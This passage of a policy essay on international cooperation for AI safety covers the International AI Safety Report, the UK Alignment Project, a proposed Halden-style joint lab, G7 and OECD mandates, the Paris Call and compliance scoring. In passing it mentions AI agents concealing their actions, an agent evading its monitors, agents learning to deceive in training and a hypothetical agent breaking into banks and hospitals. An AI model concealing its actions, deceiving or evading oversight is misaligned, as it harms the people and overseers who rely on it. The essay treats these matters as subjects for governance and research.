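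The OECD nominated a panel member and contributed research on how AI might develop by 2030, which the report uses for its scenarios. The 2026 edition narrows its scope to risks that arise from the most capable systems, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The report makes no policy recommendations, but others can build on it. Tiedrich's roadmap on the OECD site, for example, starts from the report's finding of an evaluation gap.

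The British institute, AISI, provides the report's secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing it until countries find a long-term international host. The OECD is a plausible candidate because it has permanent staff and already collects data on AI incidents. But China, which nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, so the report might lose one of its most important participants if the secretariat moved to the OECD.

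A move to the UN would avoid that problem but overlap with the work of the UN's own panel of 40 experts, which published a preliminary assessment in July 2026 and will produce a full one in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Bengio co-chairs that panel too, according to Mila. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) wants governments to connect these efforts, which have mostly proceeded separately. One way would be to leave the yearly technical survey to Bengio's writers and have the UN panel write short briefs on particular events, like its Hugging Face brief, which appeared little more than two months after the attack.

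### Common agendas and bilateral agreements

A research review can identify gaps in knowledge, and an agenda can identify who might fill them. The 2025 Singapore Consensus, drawn up by researchers from several countries, groups research priorities under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. A ministry can compare its grants with such a list to find areas it has neglected, but it is not obliged to fund them.

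At its launch, the Network also announced a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content. Governments and a foundation pledged more than $11 million for that work. The Network's main publications since then have been about evaluation. GPAI's expert centres support projects by its experts, and they could also keep a list of what each member is funding.

Countries have usually found it easier to agree in pairs than in larger groups. In early 2024 the UK AI Security Institute agreed to work with Inria, France's national institute for digital science, on safety research. It then signed an agreement with its American counterpart covering joint tests, research findings, access to models and staff exchanges.

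Canada and Britain renewed a similar partnership on 13 October 2026. They will hold regular exchanges on AI capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, and work together on security standards, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The two governments promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and announced no budget.

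The channel for sensitive reports may be the most useful part for safety research. Canada and Britain intend to use the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States that already has procedures for handling secrets. But France, Germany, Italy and Japan don't belong to it, so the G7 would need another channel for research that all seven of its members should see.

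### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million to fund research into building AI that does what people intend and stays under their control. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists the Canadian and Australian safety institutes among the fund's partners, along with charities and companies such as Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

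The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing credits and advice from AISI researchers. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

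Economists at Yale and MIT are using one grant to study how rules and incentives affect AI systems' behaviour. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is using another to develop an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. It is too early to judge what the projects have achieved.

In February AISI said that applications for the fund's next round would open in the summer, but by August it said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers can't easily hire people for several years when funding may not return. The British government has since promised AISI an extra £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. That is more than four times the size of the fund, but AISI also has to fund model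 testing.

GPAI's membership fees could not fund anything similar. If all 47 member countries paid EUR 20 000 a year, they would raise EUR 940 000, less than the cost of two average grants.

### Choosing what to fund

Pooling money for safety research does little good if every government funds the same approach. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are ten approaches to a problem, each with an independent 10% chance of working, and five governments can each fund one. If all five choose the most fashionable approach, the chance of success is still about 10%. If they choose five different approaches, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Even if the extra money doubled the fashionable approach's chance to 20%, spreading the grants would be better.

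This assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently and that reviewers can't tell which is best. If one approach is clearly ahead, the governments should concentrate on it. I doubt anyone can say which alignment approach is ahead, so the Alignment Project's mixture of mathematics, economics and cognitive science seems sensible.

National interests complicate the choice. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, applicants came from 42 countries and the first grants went to projects in eight. Those eight may have had the strongest proposals, but a finance minister will still ask why her country should contribute if its universities receive nothing. The European Space Agency addresses this by awarding contracts to each member's industry roughly in proportion to what the member pays, but such a rule can force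 a fund to reject better proposals. A fund could compromise by awarding most of its money on merit and reserving a small part for teams from under-represented members.

Alignment is also a small field, and the same people advise funds and apply to them. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* named Bengio among the project's advisers, and LawZero, which he founded, later won a grant. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so the grant isn't evidence of favouritism. But a fund that depends on several governments' trust should publish who recused themselves from which decisions.

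OpenAI says its contribution to the fund does not influence selection and only lets the fund support more projects that have already passed review. Reviewers who hope for another donation might still hesitate to support work that could embarrass the donor. Companies could weaken that incentive by committing money for several rounds at once.

Researchers can spend credits from an AI company only on that company's models, so they would need cash to study a competitor's. Britain is spending £100 million on a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits to support the work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

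### How the Halden project worked

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has organised joint research since 1958, when a group of countries agreed to carry out experiments together at a reactor in Halden, Norway, that a Norwegian research institute owned and operated. Regulators, companies and laboratories from about 20 countries eventually took part, few of which could have justified building a reactor just for these experiments. They studied how nuclear fuel behaves under stress and how operators cope with problems in a control room.

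Members agreed on a programme and budget for three years at a time. Norway, as the host, paid a large share, and the others contributed negotiated sums. A board of members approved the programme, and a group of specialists worked on the technical details.

All members received the joint results. A company could also pay for its own experiment in the reactor and keep the results private. NEA projects often reserve their data for participants for a few years before releasing it more widely. Outsiders can wait for the release, or ask to join and pay a contribution. Countries outside the NEA can take part if the existing participants agree.

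In 2018 the Norwegian institute closed the reactor permanently, and the other members had to find somewhere else for their fuel experiments. The NEA later set up a framework that uses research reactors in several countries. The control-room research continued at Halden.

### An AI version, with invented figures

Suppose eight countries start a three-year project to find out why AI agents conceal what they are doing. The project costs 60 million: 30 million for computing, 18 million for 40 researchers, 8 million for security and 4 million for administration. The host country pays 18 million, three large members pay 10 million each, and four small members pay 3 million each.

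A small member would get all the joint results for a twentieth of their cost. If a large member left after paying for one year, the remaining 40 million in funding would fall short by about 6.7 million, so the agreement should commit every member for the full three years.

| Question | Halden | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the programme? | A board of members, every three years | A board of members, with a review every six months |
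| Who owns the results? | Members share joint results; clients keep private ones | Members share everything, and there are no private experiments |
| When do outsiders see them? | Often after several years | Within six months, unless a review panel objects |
| How can outsiders take part? | By joining and contributing | By contributing money or staff, or applying for computing time |

The timetable is faster because models change quickly. I would exclude private experiments because a company could use them to make its own models more capable at public expense. Letting members contribute staff would help countries such as Kenya, which may have skilled evaluators but little money for computing.

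The Norwegian institute owned its reactor, but none of these eight governments would own a frontier model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access. A joint project would probably have to begin with downloadable models, which researchers can also retrain and examine internally. It could negotiate with developers for access to other models.

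### What to publish and who decides

The overlap between safety research and work on stronger AI already affects the Alignment Project. It is funding a Stanford team to make training more predictable, so that developers can steer models towards safer behaviour. The team will also test whether a change to the models' design speeds up training and improves performance, which would make the change attractive to developers generally.

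A paper on how an agent evaded its monitors could help an attacker as well as the people who design monitors, or end up in the training data of a later agent. The right treatment therefore depends on the topic:

| Topic | Who should see it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of evidence; statistical methods; incident procedures | Everyone | At once |
| Making models' reasoning easier to inspect; more predictable training | Everyone | After a short check for large gains in capability |
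| How an agent evaded a particular monitor | Affected developers and safety institutes, then everyone | A full account once developers have fixed the weakness |
| Ways around safeguards; experiments involving weapons knowledge | Named staff with security clearance | A general summary only |

Researchers shouldn't decide alone what to publish, because their careers depend on publishing. Security officials have the opposite bias, since people will blame them for a leak but seldom for a delay. A joint project could assign each study to a category before work begins and let a small panel of scientists and security specialists settle doubtful cases. The researchers could publish if the panel doesn't give reasons for an objection within 30 days.

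The host government would still have the final say, because its secrecy and export laws apply to work on its territory. Members should know those laws before choosing a host. The order to Anthropic in June showed how suddenly a government can cut off foreign colleagues.

A project could also separate the work physically. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes different levels of security and access, with the strictest for sensitive research and a more open level for partnerships with companies. This would let most visiting researchers work without clearance. Too much secrecy would also keep outside scientists from correcting mistakes in the research.

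### One large laboratory or many programmes

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets countries share accelerators that none would build alone. Several researchers want an equivalent for AI. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* compares local, national and international bodies and concludes that an international one is best suited to research on AI risks. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European institution with several competing lines of research into trustworthy AI and a budget of €30–35 billion over three years.

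| Programme | Money |
|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million |
| British institute (AISI), before the October increase | About £66 million a year |
| American centre | $10 million a year |
| Proposed CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years |

The annual budgets come from *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint. Even the lower figure for the proposed laboratory is roughly a thousand times the Alignment Project's first round of funding.

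The best argument for spending so much is that some experiments need it. *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that independent researchers mostly work with models about the size of GPT-2, released in 2019, while companies have most of the equipment and expertise. Model size is less of a limit now that anyone can download much larger models. But if agents learn to deceive during training, as the UN panel's findings suggest, scientists may need to train large models in different ways and compare them. A £1 million grant won't pay for that, and a company has little reason to publish results that show a fault in its product.

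Opponents reply that a laboratory would address the wrong problem. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, so governments should first agree on prohibitions and then create a body to verify them. Some politicians seem to have similar priorities. In September 2026, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). This work differs from running a research laboratory, but verifiers still need someone to develop methods that work.

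*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that after a joint project had failed several safety tests, its managers would be tempted to go ahead anyway to avoid the embarrassment of another delay. It compares this to NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger after repeated postponements. This is a strong argument against a joint effort to build AI smarter than people. It applies less to a laboratory that only studies safety, although such a laboratory might gradually start building frontier models to have something to study.

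Brundage favours the idea in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, but thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments. Countries would have to agree on a site, a director, security rules and who may use the discoveries. The Alignment Project, by contrast, announced its first grants seven months after its launch.

The best argument for separate national programmes is that they can start quickly, try different ideas and continue if one of them fails. When Halden closed, all its members lost access to the reactor at the same time. National programmes also check one another's work, whereas a dominant laboratory could make its preferred theory hard to challenge.

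For most safety research, separate programmes seem better to me, provided that governments share their plans and fund work that those programmes miss. For large training experiments, however, a few governments could jointly rent computing power to study one question for a fixed term, much as Halden's members did with a reactor. If they renewed the project twice and still needed more computing power than they could rent, the case for a permanent laboratory would be stronger than it is now.

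## Turning a G7 statement into a working OECD instrument

Whether countries want to rent computing power together or warn one another about a rogue agent, somebody has to start the work and keep it going. The G7 has no staff of its own, so a promise in one of its statements leads nowhere until a government or another organisation takes it up. When that organisation is the OECD, the procedure has roughly five steps:

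1. Officials in a G7 working group draft a text, and the country that holds the presidency leads on the wording.
2. Ministers or leaders agree to it. If they can't, the host may issue a chair's statement, which describes the discussion on the host's own authority.
3. The G7 asks the OECD to do something specific.
4. The OECD finds staff and money, and its own members accept the work.
5. Governments or companies use the result.

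Work can stall at any of these steps. Members may fail to agree, or they may agree on a text without requesting any action. At the fourth step, the 31 of 38 OECD members outside the G7 may prefer other uses of the Secretariat's time. A new G7 presidency can also bring new priorities before the old ones have produced anything.

### How the Hiroshima process reached its first reports

The Hiroshima AI Process got through all five steps, in 23 months.

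| Stage | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the code of conduct | May 2023 | October 2023 | 5 |
| Before the request to the OECD | October 2023 | March 2024 | 5 |
| Drafting the questionnaire | March 2024 | July 2024 | 4 |
| Pilot | July 2024 | September 2024 | 2 |
| Revision and work on the website | September 2024 | February 2025 | 5 |
| Companies' first reports | February 2025 | April 2025 | 2 |

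The G7 launched the process and agreed on the code under Japan's presidency, but the code did not yet include a way to find out who applied it. Italy took over the presidency in January 2024, and digital ministers met in Trento on 15 March. In line with what the ministers had agreed, the G7's digital and technology working group asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring the code's voluntary application, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). G7 leaders backed the idea at their Apulia summit that June.

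The OECD tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, and G7 members saw the results 12 days later. Half of the countries, including Israel and Switzerland, were outside the G7. No organisation from Italy took part, although its government was leading the work. The OECD then compared the draft with other reporting schemes to cut duplication, shortened the text where it could and designed an online form.

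The second stage looks easiest to shorten. If the G7 had made its request when it published the code, the first reports might have appeared around November 2024. The OECD took 11 months from request to launch, which seems reasonable for a questionnaire that companies in many countries had to be able to answer.

Even so, 18 months passed between the code and the first reports, and AI models improved greatly in that time. METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it grew roughly sixteenfold over those 18 months. Questions about how a company manages risk can still make sense after such a change, but a list of specific tests probably would not.

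Canada, which held the next G7 presidency, had other interests. Much of the leaders' text on AI from the 2025 Kananaskis summit, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was about small businesses, jobs and energy. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance* describes a "broader retreat on governance", with flagship projects to speed up the use of AI in government and in small firms. In their *Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* of December 2025, G7 ministers recognised the framework's role and encouraged the OECD to "explore opportunities" to help readers understand the reports, but set no date for this.

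The OECD nevertheless kept collecting reports and launched version 2.0 in May 2026, 15 months after the first. A permanent Secretariat was already running the framework, so it could continue without much attention from ministers.

### What the G7 decided in May and June 2026

France made secure AI the first of its four digital priorities for 2026. On 29 May the digital ministers praised the revised reporting framework and promised to "initiate discussions" on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026) lists the OECD and members of the Network among the participants but does not specify what the talks should produce, or by when.

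The same ministers were much more specific about small businesses. With the OECD, they had developed an AI Readiness Tool that firms can use to assess their own knowledge and skills, and they promised to offer it to all companies on a G7 training website. So G7 members, including the United States, can agree on a product, a developer and a place to publish it when they all want the result.

Germany and Italy negotiated a list of the minimum information about its components that should accompany an AI system, so that people can find vulnerabilities quickly. The G7's Cybersecurity Working Group developed the list during Canada's presidency and published it in mid-May 2026, during France's, according to a G7 (2026) declaration on cybersecurity. Naming two countries as negotiators probably helped the work continue when the presidency changed.

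In their 17 June statement from Évian, G7 leaders assigned work to people who already had authority over it. The leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. They also called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about the risks, as MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports.

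Finance ministers and central bank governors agreed on their exercises for AI-driven cyberattacks four months later. They had a head start because the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), a standing body, already advised them on financial-sector cybersecurity and had issued a statement on AI the previous September. The digital ministers had no similar body for testing frontier models, and France spent the autumn trying to create one.

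### The high-level group

France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held ministerial meetings in September and October to win support for a high-level group that would test frontier models and share information about risks and incidents. She told the French Senate that the United States had declined to join the other six G7 members in a common statement and had asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to a Politico Europe report relayed by UA.News. France therefore issued a chair's statement after the online meeting of 20 October and intends to resume the talks in December.

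The details of that statement come from the Japanese communications ministry's provisional translation, as described in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). France reported a need for coordinated approaches to understanding risks and sharing information about incidents. It recommended using existing bodies and processes: the Network, the international and European standards organisations, the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance and the HAIP Reporting Framework. The statement includes the high-level group only as one option that members could consider.

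As described in the chair's statement, the group also has a smaller job than the one Le Hénanff described to the Senate. It would help existing G7 channels work together, including when a serious AI development affects several of them at once. The statement lists four such channels.

| Channel | Who takes part | Recent work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials from digital and technology ministries | The HAIP Reporting Framework |
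| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies | Minimum information about an AI system's components |
| Cyber Expert Group | Finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators | Guidance on AI and cybersecurity in finance |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Part of the foreign ministers' track | None that the statement describes |

Suppose an AI agent breaks into banks and hospitals in several G7 countries over a weekend. If each of the seven governments sends a different official to each of the four channels, 28 people may need to know, and nobody has the job of calling them all. A high-level group could reduce that to one senior official per government, who would then alert the right colleagues at home. This role is modest but useful, and the group could fill it without testing anything.

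An anonymous White House official told Politico Europe that the French proposal was vaguely defined and could create needless bureaucracy, and pointed to President Trump's own Super Intelligence Force, which brings together government and industry. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because a group that tests models needs laboratories and access to the models, unlike one that only makes telephone calls. France might do better in December if it asked only for a group to make calls.

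Press reports can make the October meeting sound more successful than it was. Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (2026) reported that members had agreed to strengthen cooperation and consider common methods of assessing risk. Members may well have said so in the meeting, but they did not sign a text committing them to either. An official who wants to rely on a G7 "agreement" should first check whether all seven governments adopted it or the host wrote it alone.

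### The Paris Call

President Macron then convened a wider and looser group. About 50 participants met by video on 9 November, including leaders of eight other countries, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a representative of the OECD, according to Al Bayan. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration for governments, companies and civil society groups to sign together.

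Six governments signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Only Canada and France belong to the G7. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil society signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counted seven companies. The declaration remains open to new signatories, so any list may become outdated.

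Signatories promised three things that would matter for the work of the OECD and the Network:

- **A common framework** for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which would build on existing ones. It would cover misuse in cyberattacks and weapons as well as loss of control.
- **A public repository** of evaluation findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format. It could also hold testing tools and protocols for deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.
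- **Incident warnings**, through better exchange of information and early-warning systems. Companies also agreed to shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

These are more concrete than anything in the G7 texts of 2026. But Macron's office gave no timetable, according to Libnanews, and the passage on the repository leaves open who will run it. Signatories recognised that the Network can help make results comparable, but did not ask it to do so.

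The OECD would be a natural host for the repository. Five of the six governments are OECD members, and the Secretariat already runs a public catalogue of AI tools. The signatories could offer to pay for a repository there without first getting all seven G7 governments to agree. The Network would still have to define the standard format, since the OECD doesn't test models.

### Five ways forward

The October statement and the Paris Call leave governments several routes. The speeds below are estimates, except the first, which is based on the 11 months the HAIP questionnaire took.

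| Route | Speed | Legal weight | Cost | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to the OECD's AI governance working party | About a year | None | A few staff | All seven G7 members for a G7 request, and support within the OECD |
| OECD Recommendation | One to two years | Political commitment | Negotiation and later reviews | No OECD member voting against |
| OECD Decision | Several years | Binding, except on members that abstain | New national laws, and inspectors | No OECD member voting against |
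| G7 high-level group | Weeks, once members agree | None | Officials' time | All seven G7 members |
| New "technology stability board" | Probably years | Depends on its founding agreement | A secretariat, testers and secure facilities | At least the countries where the main developers are based |

A mandate to the working party suits tasks that mainly require reading, comparing and writing, such as the comparison of risk assessment frameworks. That comparison should be quicker than the HAIP questionnaire because no company has to fill anything in. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the November talks that countries may choose different approaches to monitoring models. A comparison would allow for those differences, while a single common framework might not.

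A Recommendation takes longer because delegates negotiate every line, but it remains in force when ministers change. The OECD began work on its AI Principles in 2018 and adopted them in May 2019. Governments could commit, in a new Recommendation or an amendment to the Principles, to naming an office for AI warnings and to telling other countries about incidents that affect them. Countries outside the OECD could also adhere, as several have to the Principles.

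It is too early for a Decision on accepting test results because governments have no agreed test methods for frontier models and no inspectors to check the laboratories. A narrower Decision, such as one requiring governments to pass on incident warnings, would be easier to justify. Governments would still need domestic powers to get the information from developers.

The United States keeps its veto when a proposal moves from the G7 to the OECD. Under Article 6 of the OECD's founding convention, the Council acts by mutual agreement, so one member can block a Recommendation or a Decision by voting against it, though not by abstaining. The other six G7 members therefore have to judge whether Washington would oppose a proposal or be content to abstain. An abstention is more likely if the text places no duties on American companies.

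The high-level group is the only quick option, and the only one of much use in an emergency. It would be poorly suited to running a long project, because its members would be senior people with other jobs and its chair would change every year. Governments could have both the group and an OECD mandate, since they do different things.

Canada has proposed the most ambitious route. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken to G7 counterparts about an international "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had said the week before that a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense. That board, which Carney once chaired, coordinates the authorities that supervise banks and markets around the world.

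G7 finance ministers and central bankers founded the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, and G20 leaders enlarged it into the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. An AI board could also begin as a small forum and admit more countries later.

But the Financial Stability Board only coordinates national authorities that have the legal power to inspect banks, and most countries have no such authority for frontier AI. A board that evaluated models itself would need what the American and British institutes have spent years building. If it only coordinated the institutes, it would repeat much of the Network's work. Canada's proposal would be stronger if it began with what the Network lacks, a way for ministers to respond together to an alarming test result.

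### What the US presidency could change in 2027

The United States will set the G7's agenda from January 2027, including for any working groups that remain. American officials have been fairly consistent about what they want.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance called for rules that foster AI and warned against regulation that could hold it back. Sixty-one countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. In September 2026 the United States hosted the G20's innovation ministers in North Carolina. Jiji Press's *AI開発規制を抑制* (2026) reports that they agreed new rules should deal only with matters existing frameworks can't handle. Jiji Press reported separately that the ministers called their agreement the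 Carolina Principles.

Given that record, the G7 has little chance of agreeing on a binding instrument or a new testing organisation next year. The talks on comparing risk frameworks could also lapse, since ministers promised them only for France's presidency. American officials may prefer to concentrate on cybersecurity, where the G7 already has working groups and results. They may also want G7 texts to use the term "superintelligence", which President Trump has told federal agencies to adopt, though this would matter little if the tasks stayed the same.

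The HAIP Reporting Framework is safer because the OECD runs it, participation is voluntary, and the United States agreed in May to a declaration that praised it. It could continue through a year of American indifference much as it did through Canada's G7 presidency.

The Carolina Principles also leave some room for new work, because they allow rules that fill gaps. No existing framework requires a developer to warn the foreign government whose computers its agent has entered. A shared list of emergency contacts would create almost no bureaucracy. The US government has already announced an AI-incident channel with China, so it doesn't object to such channels in general. It might accept one for allies more readily if it could launch the channel as its own initiative. The US assessment, which the other members are waiting for, could improve or worsen these prospects.

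Governments that find the G7 closed can turn to the G20, where Britain takes over the presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to make AI a top priority, according to Libnanews, and has offered the British institute's expertise. Like the G7, the G20 includes the United States, but it also includes China, India and Brazil, whose membership makes agreement more valuable and much harder to reach.

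### What a usable mandate contains

A mandate is more likely to produce results, whoever chairs the meeting, if it specifies the task, owner, budget, deadline and review. The 29 May promise to discuss risk assessment frameworks specifies almost none of these. The last column below shows how ministers could rewrite it, with invented figures.

| Point | Declaration of 29 May | A usable version |
|---|---|---|
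| Task | Discussions to improve understanding and comparability | Publish a table that matches the clauses of members' risk assessment rules and marks the differences |
| Owner | The French presidency, until 31 December | The OECD's Working Party on AI Governance; each government checks the entries on its own rules |
| Budget | Not stated | EUR 400 000 a year for three staff and translation, from members who pledge it by name |
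| Deadline | Not stated | A draft in four months and publication in nine |
| Review | Not stated | After a year, ask regulators and companies whether they used the table, then revise it or stop |

The task should be one whose completion outsiders can verify, such as producing a table. If the task is only to hold discussions, officials can truthfully report for years that those discussions are continuing.

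The owner of the table needs the authority to finish it, because if all seven governments must approve the final version, any of them can delay it by never replying. Ministers could instead give each government 30 days to correct the entries about its own rules, after which the OECD would publish the table.

The Secretariat has many other requests to deal with, so an unfunded task will usually wait behind a funded one, even if ministers have warmly welcomed it. Naming the contributors shows which governments want the result enough to pay for it.

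The deadlines should allow for the change of presidency. If members agreed to this mandate in December 2026, the draft would be due in April 2027 and the table in September, both under an American chair. France would therefore need US agreement for the OECD to continue the work, and should ask for it in the same text.

The review should include closing the project as an option. In 2024 the G7 said only that the HAIP framework "could be continuously improved" after its first use. The OECD improved it, but nobody had to decide by a fixed date whether the reports were worth the effort. One simple test for the comparison table would be whether any regulator had changed a form or a definition after reading it.

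## Checking compliance and dealing with those outside

Even a well-written mandate can fail if governments and companies don't keep their promises. Neither the G7 nor the OECD can fine a developer for ignoring the Hiroshima code of conduct. They can make violations easier to notice, which may lead customers to switch to other developers or legislators to pass a law. The tools range from a questionnaire that a company can answer vaguely to a public list of offenders.

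| Tool | What a broken promise may cost | State for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Embarrassment, if anyone reads closely | HAIP reports, whose substance the OECD doesn't verify |
| Independent scoring | A poor public score | University of Toronto scores for G7 governments |
| Peer review | Critical findings from other governments | Partial: an OECD index tracks countries' progress on the AI Principles |
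| Procurement conditions | Government contracts | Proposed |
| Third-party audit | A bad report, and possibly legal trouble | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Listing | Customers, loans and investment | Nothing comparable yet |

### Why a company would report

Small firms benefit from submitting a HAIP report because it gets them noticed. Bogen and colleagues found that some listed every standard they follow to seem more mature than their size would suggest, and that others mixed real information with advertising. A famous developer gains less because its customers already know it.

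Larger companies might report to earn a reputation for being careful, but this doesn't work well because the reports are too hard to compare. Somebody else therefore has to reward good reporting.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large business customers could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts, choose partners or give grants. Suppose a ministry scores bids out of 100, with 5 of those points for a current report that gives specific answers. A bidder with 84 points on the other criteria and such a report would beat one with 86 and no report. An official would have to read the reports, because otherwise a report that was just a page of links would earn the same 5 points.

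The rule could also be unfair to bidders from countries whose organisations aren't eligible to submit a report, because they would lose the points however careful they were. The ministry could avoid this by accepting another document that covers the same questions.

### How researchers in Toronto score G7 promises

Governments make promises too, and the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group has checked a selection of them every year since 1996. Volunteers search public documents and news reports for what each member did between one summit and the next. They follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which has three scores:

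- **+1** for full or nearly full compliance
- **0** for work in progress, or for a government that something outside its control has blocked
- **−1** for failure, or nearly complete failure, to act

The researchers average the members' scores and convert the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100. In 2025, for example, G7 leaders promised to keep investing in programmes that help small firms adopt AI. Six members, counting the EU, scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average is 6/8, or 0.75, which converts to 88%.

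These percentages are easy to misread. If all eight members had started work on the promise but none had kept it, the score would be 50%.

Under the manual, a statement's wording determines whether it counts as a commitment. "Commit" and "pledge" qualify, "encourage" and "support" sometimes do, and "welcome" and "urge" do not. The digital ministers' praise for the HAIP Reporting Framework in May 2026 would probably not count. Their promise to "initiate discussions" on risk assessment frameworks might count, but a single meeting could be enough to fulfil it.

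### The scores on AI

| Summit | Commitments scored | Average | AI commitments among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 20 of 653 | 96% | None; the closest, on digital trust, scored 94% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 20 of 469 | 92% | Equal opportunities at work: 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 20 of 148 | 80% | Small firms: 88%; energy systems: 88% |

The figures come from three of the group's final reports: Hazra and Bisagni (2024), in *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*; Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*; and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*. G7 members have kept their three AI commitments fairly well by this measure, but none of the commitments concerns dangerous models. Governments usually want to help small firms anyway, so a high score doesn't show that the G7 changed what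 they did.

Three commitments is also a small sample. In *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, Nancy Scott counts 33 technology commitments from the 2024 summit and 70 from 2025. The shares she gives imply that about 75 of these concerned AI, so the researchers scored roughly one AI commitment in 25.

Scott, who advises the research group and is a senior lawyer at the technology company Cisco, puts average compliance on digital technology and AI over the years at 74%, compared with 78% for all subjects. The 74% is hard to reconcile with her yearly figures, which range from 72% to 100%. She also reports large differences between members, from 90% for the United Kingdom to 51% for Italy.

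A change of government can quickly undo a promise. The United States scored 95% on the Apulia commitments in December 2024. By May 2025, four months into a new administration, Rudolph and MacKellar had lowered its score to 75%. Its score on the AI commitment was still +1, so the new government had dropped other promises.

The group could make its scores more useful for AI safety by choosing at least one safety commitment to score each year and publishing in advance what would earn a +1. For a promise to share incident warnings, a member might need to name an office that receives them and show that the office answered a test message.

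### Evaluation by other governments

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has gone much further than scoring. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its secretariat is at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), the FATF's 16 original members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight others, including Australia and Switzerland.

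FATF members check one another through *mutual evaluations*. Experts from several governments read a country's laws, visit the country and interview officials and banks. They rate whether the country has the rules that FATF recommends and, separately, whether those rules work. The members discuss the experts' report before adopting it. Lagarda and Verastegui note that the current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, puts more weight on whether the rules work.

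A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF can put it on one of two public lists:

- The **grey list** is for countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan and a timetable for fixing them.
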